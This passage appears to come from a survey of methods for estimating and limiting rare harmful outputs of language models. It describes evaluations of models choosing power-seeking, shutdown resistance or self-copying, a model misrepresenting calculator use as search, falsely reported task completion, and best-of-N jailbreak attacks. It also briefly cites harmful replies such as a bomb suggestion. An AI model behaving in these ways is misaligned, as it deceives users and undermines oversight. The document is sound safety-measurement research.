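Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model seldom produces some of the original model's failures. Suppose the original model's harmful replies take two forms, each with a probability of 0.00005. The altered model produces the first form in half of its replies, but the second in only one reply out of 10,000. A reply of the first form then has a weight of 0.0001, and one of the second form has a weight of 0.5.

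| Replies of the second form among 500 samples | Chance | Estimate (true rate 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.00005 |
| One | 5% | 0.00105 |

The average over many runs is correct, but a single run gives either half the true rate or more than ten times it. In most runs, the tester would see no warning sign, because all the harmful replies would have similar weights.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found errors of this kind in tests of insecure code. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B to avoid certain flaws, then measured how often the flaws still occurred. In one task, the model had to complete a function that checks a secret token. An ordinary comparison can stop at the first wrong character, so an attacker may be able to work out the token from the response times. The safe version is designed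 to prevent this.

When a program could fail in only one way, importance sampling was accurate, with a typical error of about 20%. Longer functions could fail in several ways, and for these, one estimate was 77 times too low and another was 11 times too high. The large errors occurred when the altered model had written few or none of the failing programs that the original model writes.

The researchers' own method, ALE, extrapolates from a trend instead. It reverses the change that safety training made to the model's token probabilities and exaggerates the reversal until the flaw becomes common. Within a certain range, the logarithm of the failure rate changes roughly linearly with the strength of the reversal. ALE measures the rate at one strength, calculates the slope from the token probabilities of the failures and extends the line back to the trained model. In the token task, 124 of 1,024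 programs (12%) had the flaw 5.5 steps from the trained model. If the rate fell fivefold with each step back, the trained model's rate would be about 0.0017%.

Of 41 ALE estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. Of the other four, one was eight times too low and one was five times too high. ALE depends on the line staying straight, while importance sampling depends on the altered model writing the right failures. Both methods can use the same 1,024 programs, so a large gap between their estimates is a sign that at least one is wrong.

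### Random replies and random prompts

The methods so far hold the request fixed and treat the reply as random. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead gave random strings of tokens to tiny models that always chose their most probable next token. They estimated how often a particular token would come out, for tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimate could use 65,536 runs of the model, and they compared it with a count from 4.3 billion runs.

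One study compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare token. One was importance sampling over inputs, and the other fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and extended it into the tail. Importance sampling was usually more accurate, and both methods beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the rare token, and red-teamers face the same difficulty. Extending a distribution can give an estimate without any example of the failure.

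The best estimator also depends on which errors matter most. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets users choose how much more to penalize underestimates. When the loss penalized both errors about equally, the paper's new estimator did best on two of three small models and tied on the third. When it penalized underestimates much more, an older method did best because it tends to overestimate. A team checking for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer the older method, but a team with few people to investigate alarms might not.

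Dorman and colleagues returned to random replies, using a small model that writes children's stories. They measured how hard the stories were to read rather than how harmful they were. Their method repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours stories that are harder to read. The rule favours them by a known amount, so the researchers could correct for it afterwards. Using about as many tokens as 4 million ordinary samples, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. One of the hardest stories repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, and the model assigned that text a fairly high probability.

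*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the unaltered model. The method pauses generation at intervals, copies partial replies that seem to be heading towards harm and drops some of the others. For example, if two of 100 partial replies look dangerous, it might continue 50 copies of those two and 50 of the other 98. The 50 dangerous copies together still count for only 2% of the total, so the copying doesn't distort the final estimate.

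On three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the new method's average estimates differed from the reference values by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for a re-run of the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues. But on two of the three requests, the altered model in the re-run gave harmful replies less often than the original did, so the re-run wasn't a good test of importance sampling. These two requests also had failure rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, high enough that 1,024 ordinary samples would already contain about 27 and 39 harmful replies.

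The new method has a clearer advantage when people change the definition of harm after sampling. When the researchers lowered the threshold for a toxic story and reused their old samples, the error of the importance-sampling estimate grew from 3% to 58%. The altered model had learned to produce stories that were toxic by the old definition and seldom wrote the milder ones that the new definition added. The new method's error after the same change was between 1% and 14%, depending on the version.

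### RARETRAP and commercial models

Most of these methods need access to a model's internal workings or token probabilities, which companies often don't give to outsiders. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that needs only prompts and replies. It uses a second model, the surrogate, to turn random numbers into prompts, and the surrogate's vocabulary determines which prompts are likely. The researchers measured how often these prompts led to extremely long or repetitive replies. Such replies mainly waste computing power and money, so the results don't show how often a model gives dangerous advice.

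RARETRAP estimates a small probability by multiplying several larger ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, it first found that 10% of replies exceeded 878 tokens. It then explored prompts similar to those that had produced these longer replies, and 10% of the new group's replies exceeded 1,719 tokens. In the next group, 10% exceeded 8,118, and in the last group, 33.5% reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of a reply reaching the target is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This estimate took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with the same number would have found only about one such reply.

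With the same surrogate, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, and ten open models did so on 0.13% to 100%. The estimates depend heavily on the surrogate, and changing it lowered one Nvidia model's estimate from 54.5% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

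*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also varies the inputs, but identifies which ones a model tends to get wrong and samples more of those. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4, which an ordinary test of a few hundred questions would miss.

| Work | What is random | Access needed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Input | Internal activity or gradients | One particular token |
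| Parulekar and Liu | Input | Internal activity | One particular token |
| Dorman and colleagues | Reply | Replies only, in the basic version | Hard-to-read or improbable stories |
| Angell and colleagues | Reply | Model weights | Harmful replies, flattery, invented facts |
| Liu and colleagues | Reply | Internal activity, in the best version | Toxic stories, harmful replies |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Reply | Token probabilities before and after safety training | Insecure code |
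| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt | Replies only | Very long or repetitive replies |

### Judge errors at low rates

Better sampling can't correct a judge's mistakes. If the true rate of harmful replies is 0.0001 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a tester who counts flags will report a rate 11 times too high. Subtracting the expected number of false alarms would help only if the tester knew the false-alarm rate very precisely, because an error of a tenth in that rate would throw the estimate off by as much as the true rate. Missed harmful replies matter less here, because a judge that overlooks a fifth of them makes the estimate a fifth too low.

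With importance sampling, the same judge would occasionally cause large errors. Of the 500 replies from the altered model in the earlier example, about 250 are harmless. These have an average weight of about 2, because the original model writes harmless replies about twice as often as the altered one. The judge has a 78% chance of flagging none of them, in which case the estimate is about right. Otherwise, each false alarm adds about 2/500 to the estimate, which is 40 times the true rate. A tester can catch most of these errors by reading the flagged replies with the largest weights, which takes much less work than checking thousands of flags.

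Counts of requests with at least one harmful reply are especially sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, and each request had 10,000 harmless replies, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. The judge that Angell and colleagues used probably had a lower false-alarm rate. For 82% of the requests, it flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's 10,000 replies, so its false-alarm rate for that model was at most about two in 100,000 if false alarms were equally likely for every request. The rate might be higher for other models, which word their refusals differently. By the 3/m rule, showing that a judge's false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000 would require 300,000 harmless replies without a false alarm.

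The judge's threshold also leaves out severity. One reply that counted as harmful began with a legal warning and then outlined the general steps for making a fake passport. An elicitation probability counts this reply the same as precise instructions for something far more dangerous.

### Larger models and longer conversations

The five models in the main experiment have 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and none reasons at length before answering. Their failure rates can't be applied to the much larger models behind today's leading chatbots. Developers could run the same measurements on those models.

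Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and answers, although they describe how to extend their method. For a model that reasons first, the weight must cover the reasoning as well as the answer. For a conversation, the tester also needs a simulated user and must multiply the weights of all the model's replies. If the weight of each reply could be twice or half its typical value, the combined weight after ten replies could be about 1,000 times larger or smaller than typical, and a few conversations would dominate the estimate. Harm that builds up slowly, such as growing support for a user's delusion, is therefore among the hardest to measure this way.

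## Forecasting the worst failures from small tests

A developer who has measured how likely each of 1,000 test queries is to elicit a harmful reply still doesn't know the highest probability among the next 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues forecast that probability from the trend among the riskiest test queries. Their method can give a warning even if every reply in the test was harmless, because it distinguishes a query that fails once in 10,000 attempts from one that fails once in a billion.

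### A score for near misses

Elicitation probabilities can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, so the researchers convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The inner part, −ln p, is 13.8 for a probability of one in a million and 0.69 for a probability of one half. It approaches zero as the behaviour becomes certain. Taking the negative logarithm again turns these values into −2.63 and 0.37, so riskier queries score higher. The scale has no upper limit, so a line extended along it never predicts a probability above 1.

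The survival function S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. To predict its shape for very high scores, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three distributions. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has this survival function:

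S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the position of the curve and β its spread. For high scores, the term e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is tiny. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is tiny, S(ψ) is almost equal to that term, and its logarithm is:

ln S(ψ) ≈ −ψ/β + μ/β

This is a straight line in ψ, so each fixed increase in score divides the share of queries scoring higher by the same factor. The individual scores don't have to follow a Gumbel distribution, as long as their maximum tends towards one. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel over the other two distributions by analogy with how models improve during training, which is not a proof, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

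### Extending the line

The method fits a line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and therefore:

−ln n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The paper prints the last line with the sign of b reversed. Converting the score back into a probability gives −ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a), so −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

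Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities above 0.000001 and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above 0.0001. If p is the probability threshold, −ln p falls by a third between these two points, from 13.8 to 9.2. The forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third each time the fraction of queries shrinks tenfold.

| Number of queries (n) | −ln p | Probability that one query in n exceeds | Source |
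|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 0.065 | Forecast |

The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour in about 1.7% of the replies to it. In this example, a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5. With these values, the formula as printed would give 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

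Small errors in the test grow as the line extends further. If the 0.1% threshold had been half or twice as large, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.006 or 0.039.

The same line can also show what share of queries has an elicitation probability above a given level. In the example, about one query in 2.4 billion would produce the behaviour more than half the time. To forecast aggregate risk, the researchers simulate a deployment, drawing ordinary queries from the test results and the riskiest ones from the extended line.

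### Tests on dangerous information

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used only 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and for each model's version from before chat and safety training.

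For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability that the model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this probability without sampling. They compared the forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and so relies on typical queries to predict extreme ones.

The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give developers false confidence. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. It also includes a second set of tests, on misaligned choices.

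| Forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer would not know in advance whether their forecast was one of these large misses.

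As the number of test queries rose from 100 to 1,000, the average error in forecasts of worst-query risk fell from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, while the baseline hardly improved. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

The researchers describe their method as biased because its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while an unbiased method's should be too low half the time. The bias is probably larger than that comparison suggests. By definition, each query has a one in n chance of exceeding Q(n), so the highest of n queries exceeds it about 63% of the time. Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would therefore be too low in about 63% of deployments, and a rate of 34% means that the forecasts usually err on the side of caution.

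A model can give the same information in many different sentences, so any one sentence may be far less likely than a harmful reply overall. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for assuming that no later query would be worse than the worst one in the test. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The paper does not give the rate of false alarms, so a developer can't tell from this figure how far to trust a warning.

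### Misaligned choices and red-teaming budgets

The tests on misaligned choices examined how the model behaves when no one is trying to misuse it. Companies give chatbots a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as "you are a medical assistant", and some system prompts might make bad behaviour more likely. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and paired them with multiple-choice questions. Each question offered one acceptable action and one in which the model sought power, resisted being switched off, or copied itself or important data elsewhere.

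Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller where a forecast matters most, when no system prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad option. In those cases, the error was 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Answers to short multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does in a real task.

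Forecasts can also help red-teamers with a limited budget choose between a cheap model that writes many attacks and an expensive one that writes fewer but better attacks. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. From a small sample of each model's attacks, their method picked the model that would find the riskiest query in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the choice changed the result by more than a factor of 100, the method was right 79% of the time. In one example, it correctly favoured Haiku. Sonnet's attacks were better and improved faster with each extra query, but Haiku could write ten times as many, which outweighed both advantages.

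### Predicting the risk of unseen rewordings

Angell and colleagues made a more cautious kind of forecast from their importance sampling estimates. They used a random 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the risk from the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of test queries exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The predictions closely matched the results for the remaining queries.

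This calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it can't predict anything worse than the worst test query. If no test query exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, even for a billion new queries. The random split also made forecasting easier, because rewordings of the same request usually appeared on both sides. The result is therefore good evidence about new wordings of familiar requests, but weaker evidence about new subjects.

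The two approaches could work well together. Jones and colleagues used fixed sentences because sampling harmful replies took too much compute, and importance sampling could give more realistic probabilities with less compute.

### Why the line can miss

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analysed the errors of the extreme value method. Some of the error is noise from fitting a line to only ten points. With the usual way of estimating how rare each test score is, this noise tends to make forecasts too high, which may help explain the cautious bias in the original tests.

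Other errors depend on the model being tested. If the true relationship is curved rather than straight, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most dangerous case is a rare kind of query that is missing from the test. Suppose that in the earlier example, one query in 20,000 uses an unusual trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none, in which case the line would still forecast a worst-query risk of 0.017 for a deployment of 100,000. That deployment would include about five such queries, and its worst-query risk would be at least 0.5. No method of fitting the line can correct this, because the test scores contain no information about the trick.

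Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were also too low on real prompts, for all 11 models they tested (270 million to 32 billion parameters). They used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. In one group of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues had generated their queries by giving one model a single set of instructions, so their queries may have been more uniform than those of real users.

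### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast. At each training step, they randomly divide prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, compare it with the highest scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the difference.

A model could also become predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses a prompt's score to adjust the model only when doing so would lower that score.

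The researchers tried this in a game in which a small language model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer search had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts would usually contain none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts would usually contain at least one. The researchers' training method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which made typical errors about eight times smaller. Training the model directly to keep the password reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both methods made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely.

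The advantage was less clear elsewhere. In a simulated grid with traps, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training to reach the goal safely reduced it by a factor of 15. After the researchers also corrected each forecast for its past errors, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version preserved normal replies, improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 groups of new prompts, and reduced the squared error threefold overall.

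A model trained this way might learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The score in the password game covers only the first token of a reply, so the model could learn to reveal the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before. They have not tried the method on models above 8 billion parameters. The method also requires scores for thousands of deployment-like prompts during training, which is the work that forecasting is supposed to avoid, so it would make most sense for a developer who expects to need many forecasts later.

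### Attackers and longer forecasts

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source. Their simulated attackers don't learn from failed attempts, but real ones do. A forecast of the worst of 100,000 independent attacks could therefore be much too low for a single attacker who makes 1,000 attempts and improves each time.

The researchers also tested their forecasts only on deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test. They expect longer forecasts to work because these need only "slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic chart. This is optimistic, because a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion covers a millionfold increase, and the billion could include many kinds of query that are too rare to appear in the test.

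Research on repeated attacks gives another reason for caution. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) presents a way to use a few attempts per request to predict how many requests will succeed after many attempts. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success rates in medium-sized open models did not follow a fixed power law as the number of attempts grew. With very many attempts, the shape of the curve depended on the hardest prompts in a set of only 400. Jones and colleagues extend a different curve, but this result shows that a trend can change outside the range where researchers measured it.

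Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. A company could measure the elicitation probabilities of a sample of incoming queries and update the line as usage changes. That would reduce the problem of outdated tests, but a sudden new attack could still succeed before the next update.

### Forecasts checked against real use

Jones and colleagues used simulated deployments, so their results don't show how the method would perform on real traffic. OpenAI has compared a different kind of forecast with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. A language model then judged how many of the new replies broke the rules. They forecast that the same share of replies would break the rules after release.

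OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations and several models in the GPT-5 series. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, but they were closer for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

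The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they repeated the simulation with conversations from after the release. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Changes in what users asked would, on their own, have made the predictions wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5.

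This gives some support to the assumption that past queries resemble future ones, at least over a few months of ordinary use. Older data gave worse results. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replaced recent conversations with WildChat and still got useful estimates for ordinary chat. But errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most associated with agents, such as falsely reporting that a task is finished. People rarely used chatbots as agents when WildChat was collected.

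OpenAI's method counts failures instead of extrapolating from near misses, so it can't forecast the rarest failures. OpenAI estimates that the rarest failures it could forecast in its experiments occur in about one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, a failure at that rate would occur about 13,000 times a day. The extreme value method is meant for rarer failures, but checking its forecasts against real traffic would require elicitation probabilities for a very large number of users' queries.

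OpenAI now publishes some of its forecasts when it releases a model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's rules on harassment. It also predicted about 40% more sexual content violations than with GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad replies about mental health. Outsiders can check such forecasts only if the company keeps measuring in the same way. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

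## Choosing prompts and training models to limit the worst outputs

Developers can try to reduce rare failures by changing a model's instructions or training it further. They usually compare versions by average score, which can favour a version whose worst outputs are more harmful. Some researchers instead choose between versions using VaR or CVaR, which SHARP used only to rank finished models.

### How Prompt Risk Control works

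*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing a system prompt. The paper tests it on models that are now several generations old, but the statistics would work the same way for a newer one.

The developer first decides how to score the harm in each reply (the loss), which risk measure to use, how high it may be and how much confidence is enough. For example, the developer might want 95% confidence that the most toxic 5% of replies have an average toxicity of at most 0.3. The method then has five steps:

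1. Write several candidate system prompts and collect a random sample of the queries that the chatbot will receive.
2. Generate a reply to every query under each candidate prompt, and score the replies.
3. For each candidate, sort the losses and draw up a pessimistic version of them, in which high losses are more common than they were in the test.
4. Calculate the risk measure from the pessimistic version. For the CVaR of the worst 5%, this means averaging its highest 5% of losses.
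5. Discard every candidate whose result is above the limit.

With 95% probability, all the remaining prompts meet the requirement. The developer can then use the same test data to choose the most helpful one. The chance that a bad prompt passes by luck grows with the number of candidates, so the method divides the permitted 5% error among them. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25%, which makes the pessimistic version of its losses more pessimistic.

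The method needs only a model's replies, so it works with commercial models as long as the company doesn't change the model without notice. Sometimes no candidate passes. In two tests on summarising news articles, the losses were so high that the bounds were close to the maximum and of little use.

### Tests on chat, code and medical questions

In their chat experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on 3,500 queries from an Anthropic dataset. Detoxify scored the toxicity of each reply, and another model scored its helpfulness. The researchers wanted 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies would have a toxicity of 0.05 or less. This requirement limits VaR, but the method can also limit CVaR.

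The prompt with the highest average helpfulness did not meet the requirement. It told the chatbot to "provide accurate information, share wisdom, and be friendly". Among the prompts that passed, the most helpful one told it to focus on "spreading positivity, sharing knowledge, and being kind". When asked how to sabotage a roller coaster so that everyone would die, the model suggested a bomb with the "be friendly" prompt and refused with the "being kind" prompt, a difference few developers could have predicted from the wording.

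The requirement still left out the worst 7.5% of replies. Detoxify also scores the reply without the question, so it can miss dangerous help that is politely worded. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the best way to poison a large water supply, and the chatbot offers to help and asks what kind of poisoning the user has in mind.

The code experiment bounded the average failure rate, not the severity of the worst outputs. CodeLlama-7b wrote ten programs for each of 500 simple Python problems, and a problem counted as a failure only if all ten programs failed its tests. At this sample size, the simplest bound, Hoeffding's inequality, adds about 5.5 percentage points to the observed failure rate. A more refined bound was tighter. Counting only the best of ten programs hides most mistakes. If each program had an independent 60% chance of failing, all ten would fail only 0.6% of the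 time. The tests also checked only whether the code worked, not whether it was secure.

A third experiment measured how unevenly errors fell across summaries of patients' questions. The method chose a prompt that spread errors more evenly than the prompt with the highest average summary quality, so the researchers had to give up some average quality for a fairer result.

### When real queries differ from test queries

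These guarantees hold only if the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. Zollo and colleagues also developed a correction for when the sources differ, which developers can use if they have scored replies to one set of queries and unscored examples of the queries they expect in use.

A classifier estimates how common each kind of query is in real use relative to the test. If medical questions make up 10% of the test and 30% of real use, their ratio is 3, and the ratio for all other questions is 70/90, or 0.78. The method keeps each test query with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the highest ratio. In this example, it would keep every medical question and about 26% of the others. The remaining test set would have the same proportions as real use, but the method would discard two-thirds of the test data.

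The ratios are estimates, so the method adds a further margin. If each ratio's possible values span at most ε, the margin is ε/(1 − ε). With an ε of 0.02, the developer would have to treat about another 2% of replies as having the maximum loss.

The researchers tried this with 40,000 scored queries from the Anthropic dataset and the 38,961 attacks crowdworkers wrote for Ganguli and colleagues. They estimated the median toxicity of replies to the attacks.

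| Estimate | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Upper bound without the correction | 0.00078 |
| Upper bound with the correction | 0.01541 |
| Actual value | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound was slightly too low. The corrected bound held, but it was about 19 times the actual value, and a median doesn't measure how bad the worst replies are. The correction also assumes that a given query is equally likely to draw a harmful reply in both settings. It needs examples of the new queries too, which a developer doesn't have for an attack that nobody has tried yet.

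### What 2,000 tests can guarantee

The size of the pessimistic margin determines how far into the tail a guarantee can reach. A simple margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. For n test queries and a permitted error of δ, its one-sided form gives:

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of replies at or below any given loss is at most ε below the share in the test. For 2,000 queries and 95% confidence, ε is √(3.0/4,000), or about 0.027. Even if all 2,000 replies were harmless, the developer would have to assume that 2.7% of future replies have the maximum loss. With 20 candidate prompts, this rises to 3.9%.

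In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) developed the tighter bounds that Prompt Risk Control uses for its chat experiment. The DKW margin is the same for typical and extreme losses, even though a test of 2,000 queries estimates the share of losses above its highest result much more precisely than the share above its median. The Berk–Jones bound therefore uses a smaller margin in the tail. Snell and colleagues tightened it further by ignoring the low losses that don't affect CVaR.

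In an image-recognition test with losses from 0 to 1, the actual CVaR was about 0.21. A bound with the same margin everywhere, like DKW's, guaranteed only that it was below 0.97. The Berk–Jones bound lowered this to 0.45, and the new version lowered it to 0.42, which is still about twice the actual value.

No method can remove the margin. After 2,000 clean results, any bound with 95% confidence has to allow for a failure rate of at least 0.15%, by the same 3/m rule. The table shows how this affects CVaR when every test reply has a loss of 0 and the maximum loss is 1.

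| Part of the tail | CVaR bound from DKW | Lowest possible CVaR bound |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 0.27 | 0.015 |
| Worst 5% | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 0.15 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

A bound of 1 guarantees nothing, because the loss can't be higher. To certify a failure rate below one in a million, even the tightest possible bound needs three million tests without a failure, by the 3/m rule, and the DKW margin would need about 1.5 trillion tests. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues can cover rarer failures with the same number of tests only because they assume a particular shape for the tail.

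### Filtering replies to control CVaR

A developer can also generate several replies to each query and discard the risky ones. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to set the cut-off for this filter. A classifier such as Detoxify scores the replies, and the chatbot may use only those below the cut-off. If none remain, it declines to answer. People rate the replies to a sample of queries, and the method picks the highest cut-off at which the CVaR of their ratings, plus a margin of error, stays within the limit. The guarantee therefore holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, though the filter will then reject more good replies.

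The bounds are tighter than those of Snell and colleagues, but they are proven only as the number of rated queries grows without limit. This matters for rare failures. If every reply in the sample were rated 0, the formula's estimate and its margin of error would both be 0, however small the sample. The proof excludes this case by assuming that ratings vary continuously, but a sample with no severe failures could cause a similar problem. The DKW bound is much looser, but it always allows for failures that didn't appear in the sample.

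A later paper by the same group, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption that queries keep coming from one source. Its method adjusts the controls while the system is in use, so that the CVaR of past replies approaches the target over time even if attackers change their behaviour. The method suits frequent, moderate harms such as toxic language better than a single catastrophe, because it must observe losses before it can respond to them. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) builds a similar CVaR limit into training, but its guarantee again requires test queries and real ones to come from the same source.

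### Training on the worst replies

Ordinary RLHF trains a model to raise its average reward, so many good replies can make up for a few terrible ones. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, train it to raise the average reward of its worst replies instead. If R is the reward for a reply and q is the level that a share α of rewards fall at or below, the objective is:

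J = average of R over replies with R ≤ q

This is CVaR for rewards, where low values are bad. If α is 0.2 and there are 100 prompts, the model writes one reply to each prompt, and training uses only the 20 replies with the lowest rewards. The researchers start with all 100 replies and gradually reduce the number, because a model trained only on its failures has few good replies to learn from. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

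Most of the experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In one task, the model completed film reviews and earned a higher reward for positive text. In another, it completed sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives average sentiment and non-toxicity scores on difficult prompts (higher is better). The researchers measured perplexity (lower is better) separately, on a fixed set of positive reviews.

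| Model | Film review sentiment | Film review perplexity | Non-toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | −2.61 | 44.0 | 1.66 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 44.3 | 2.56 |
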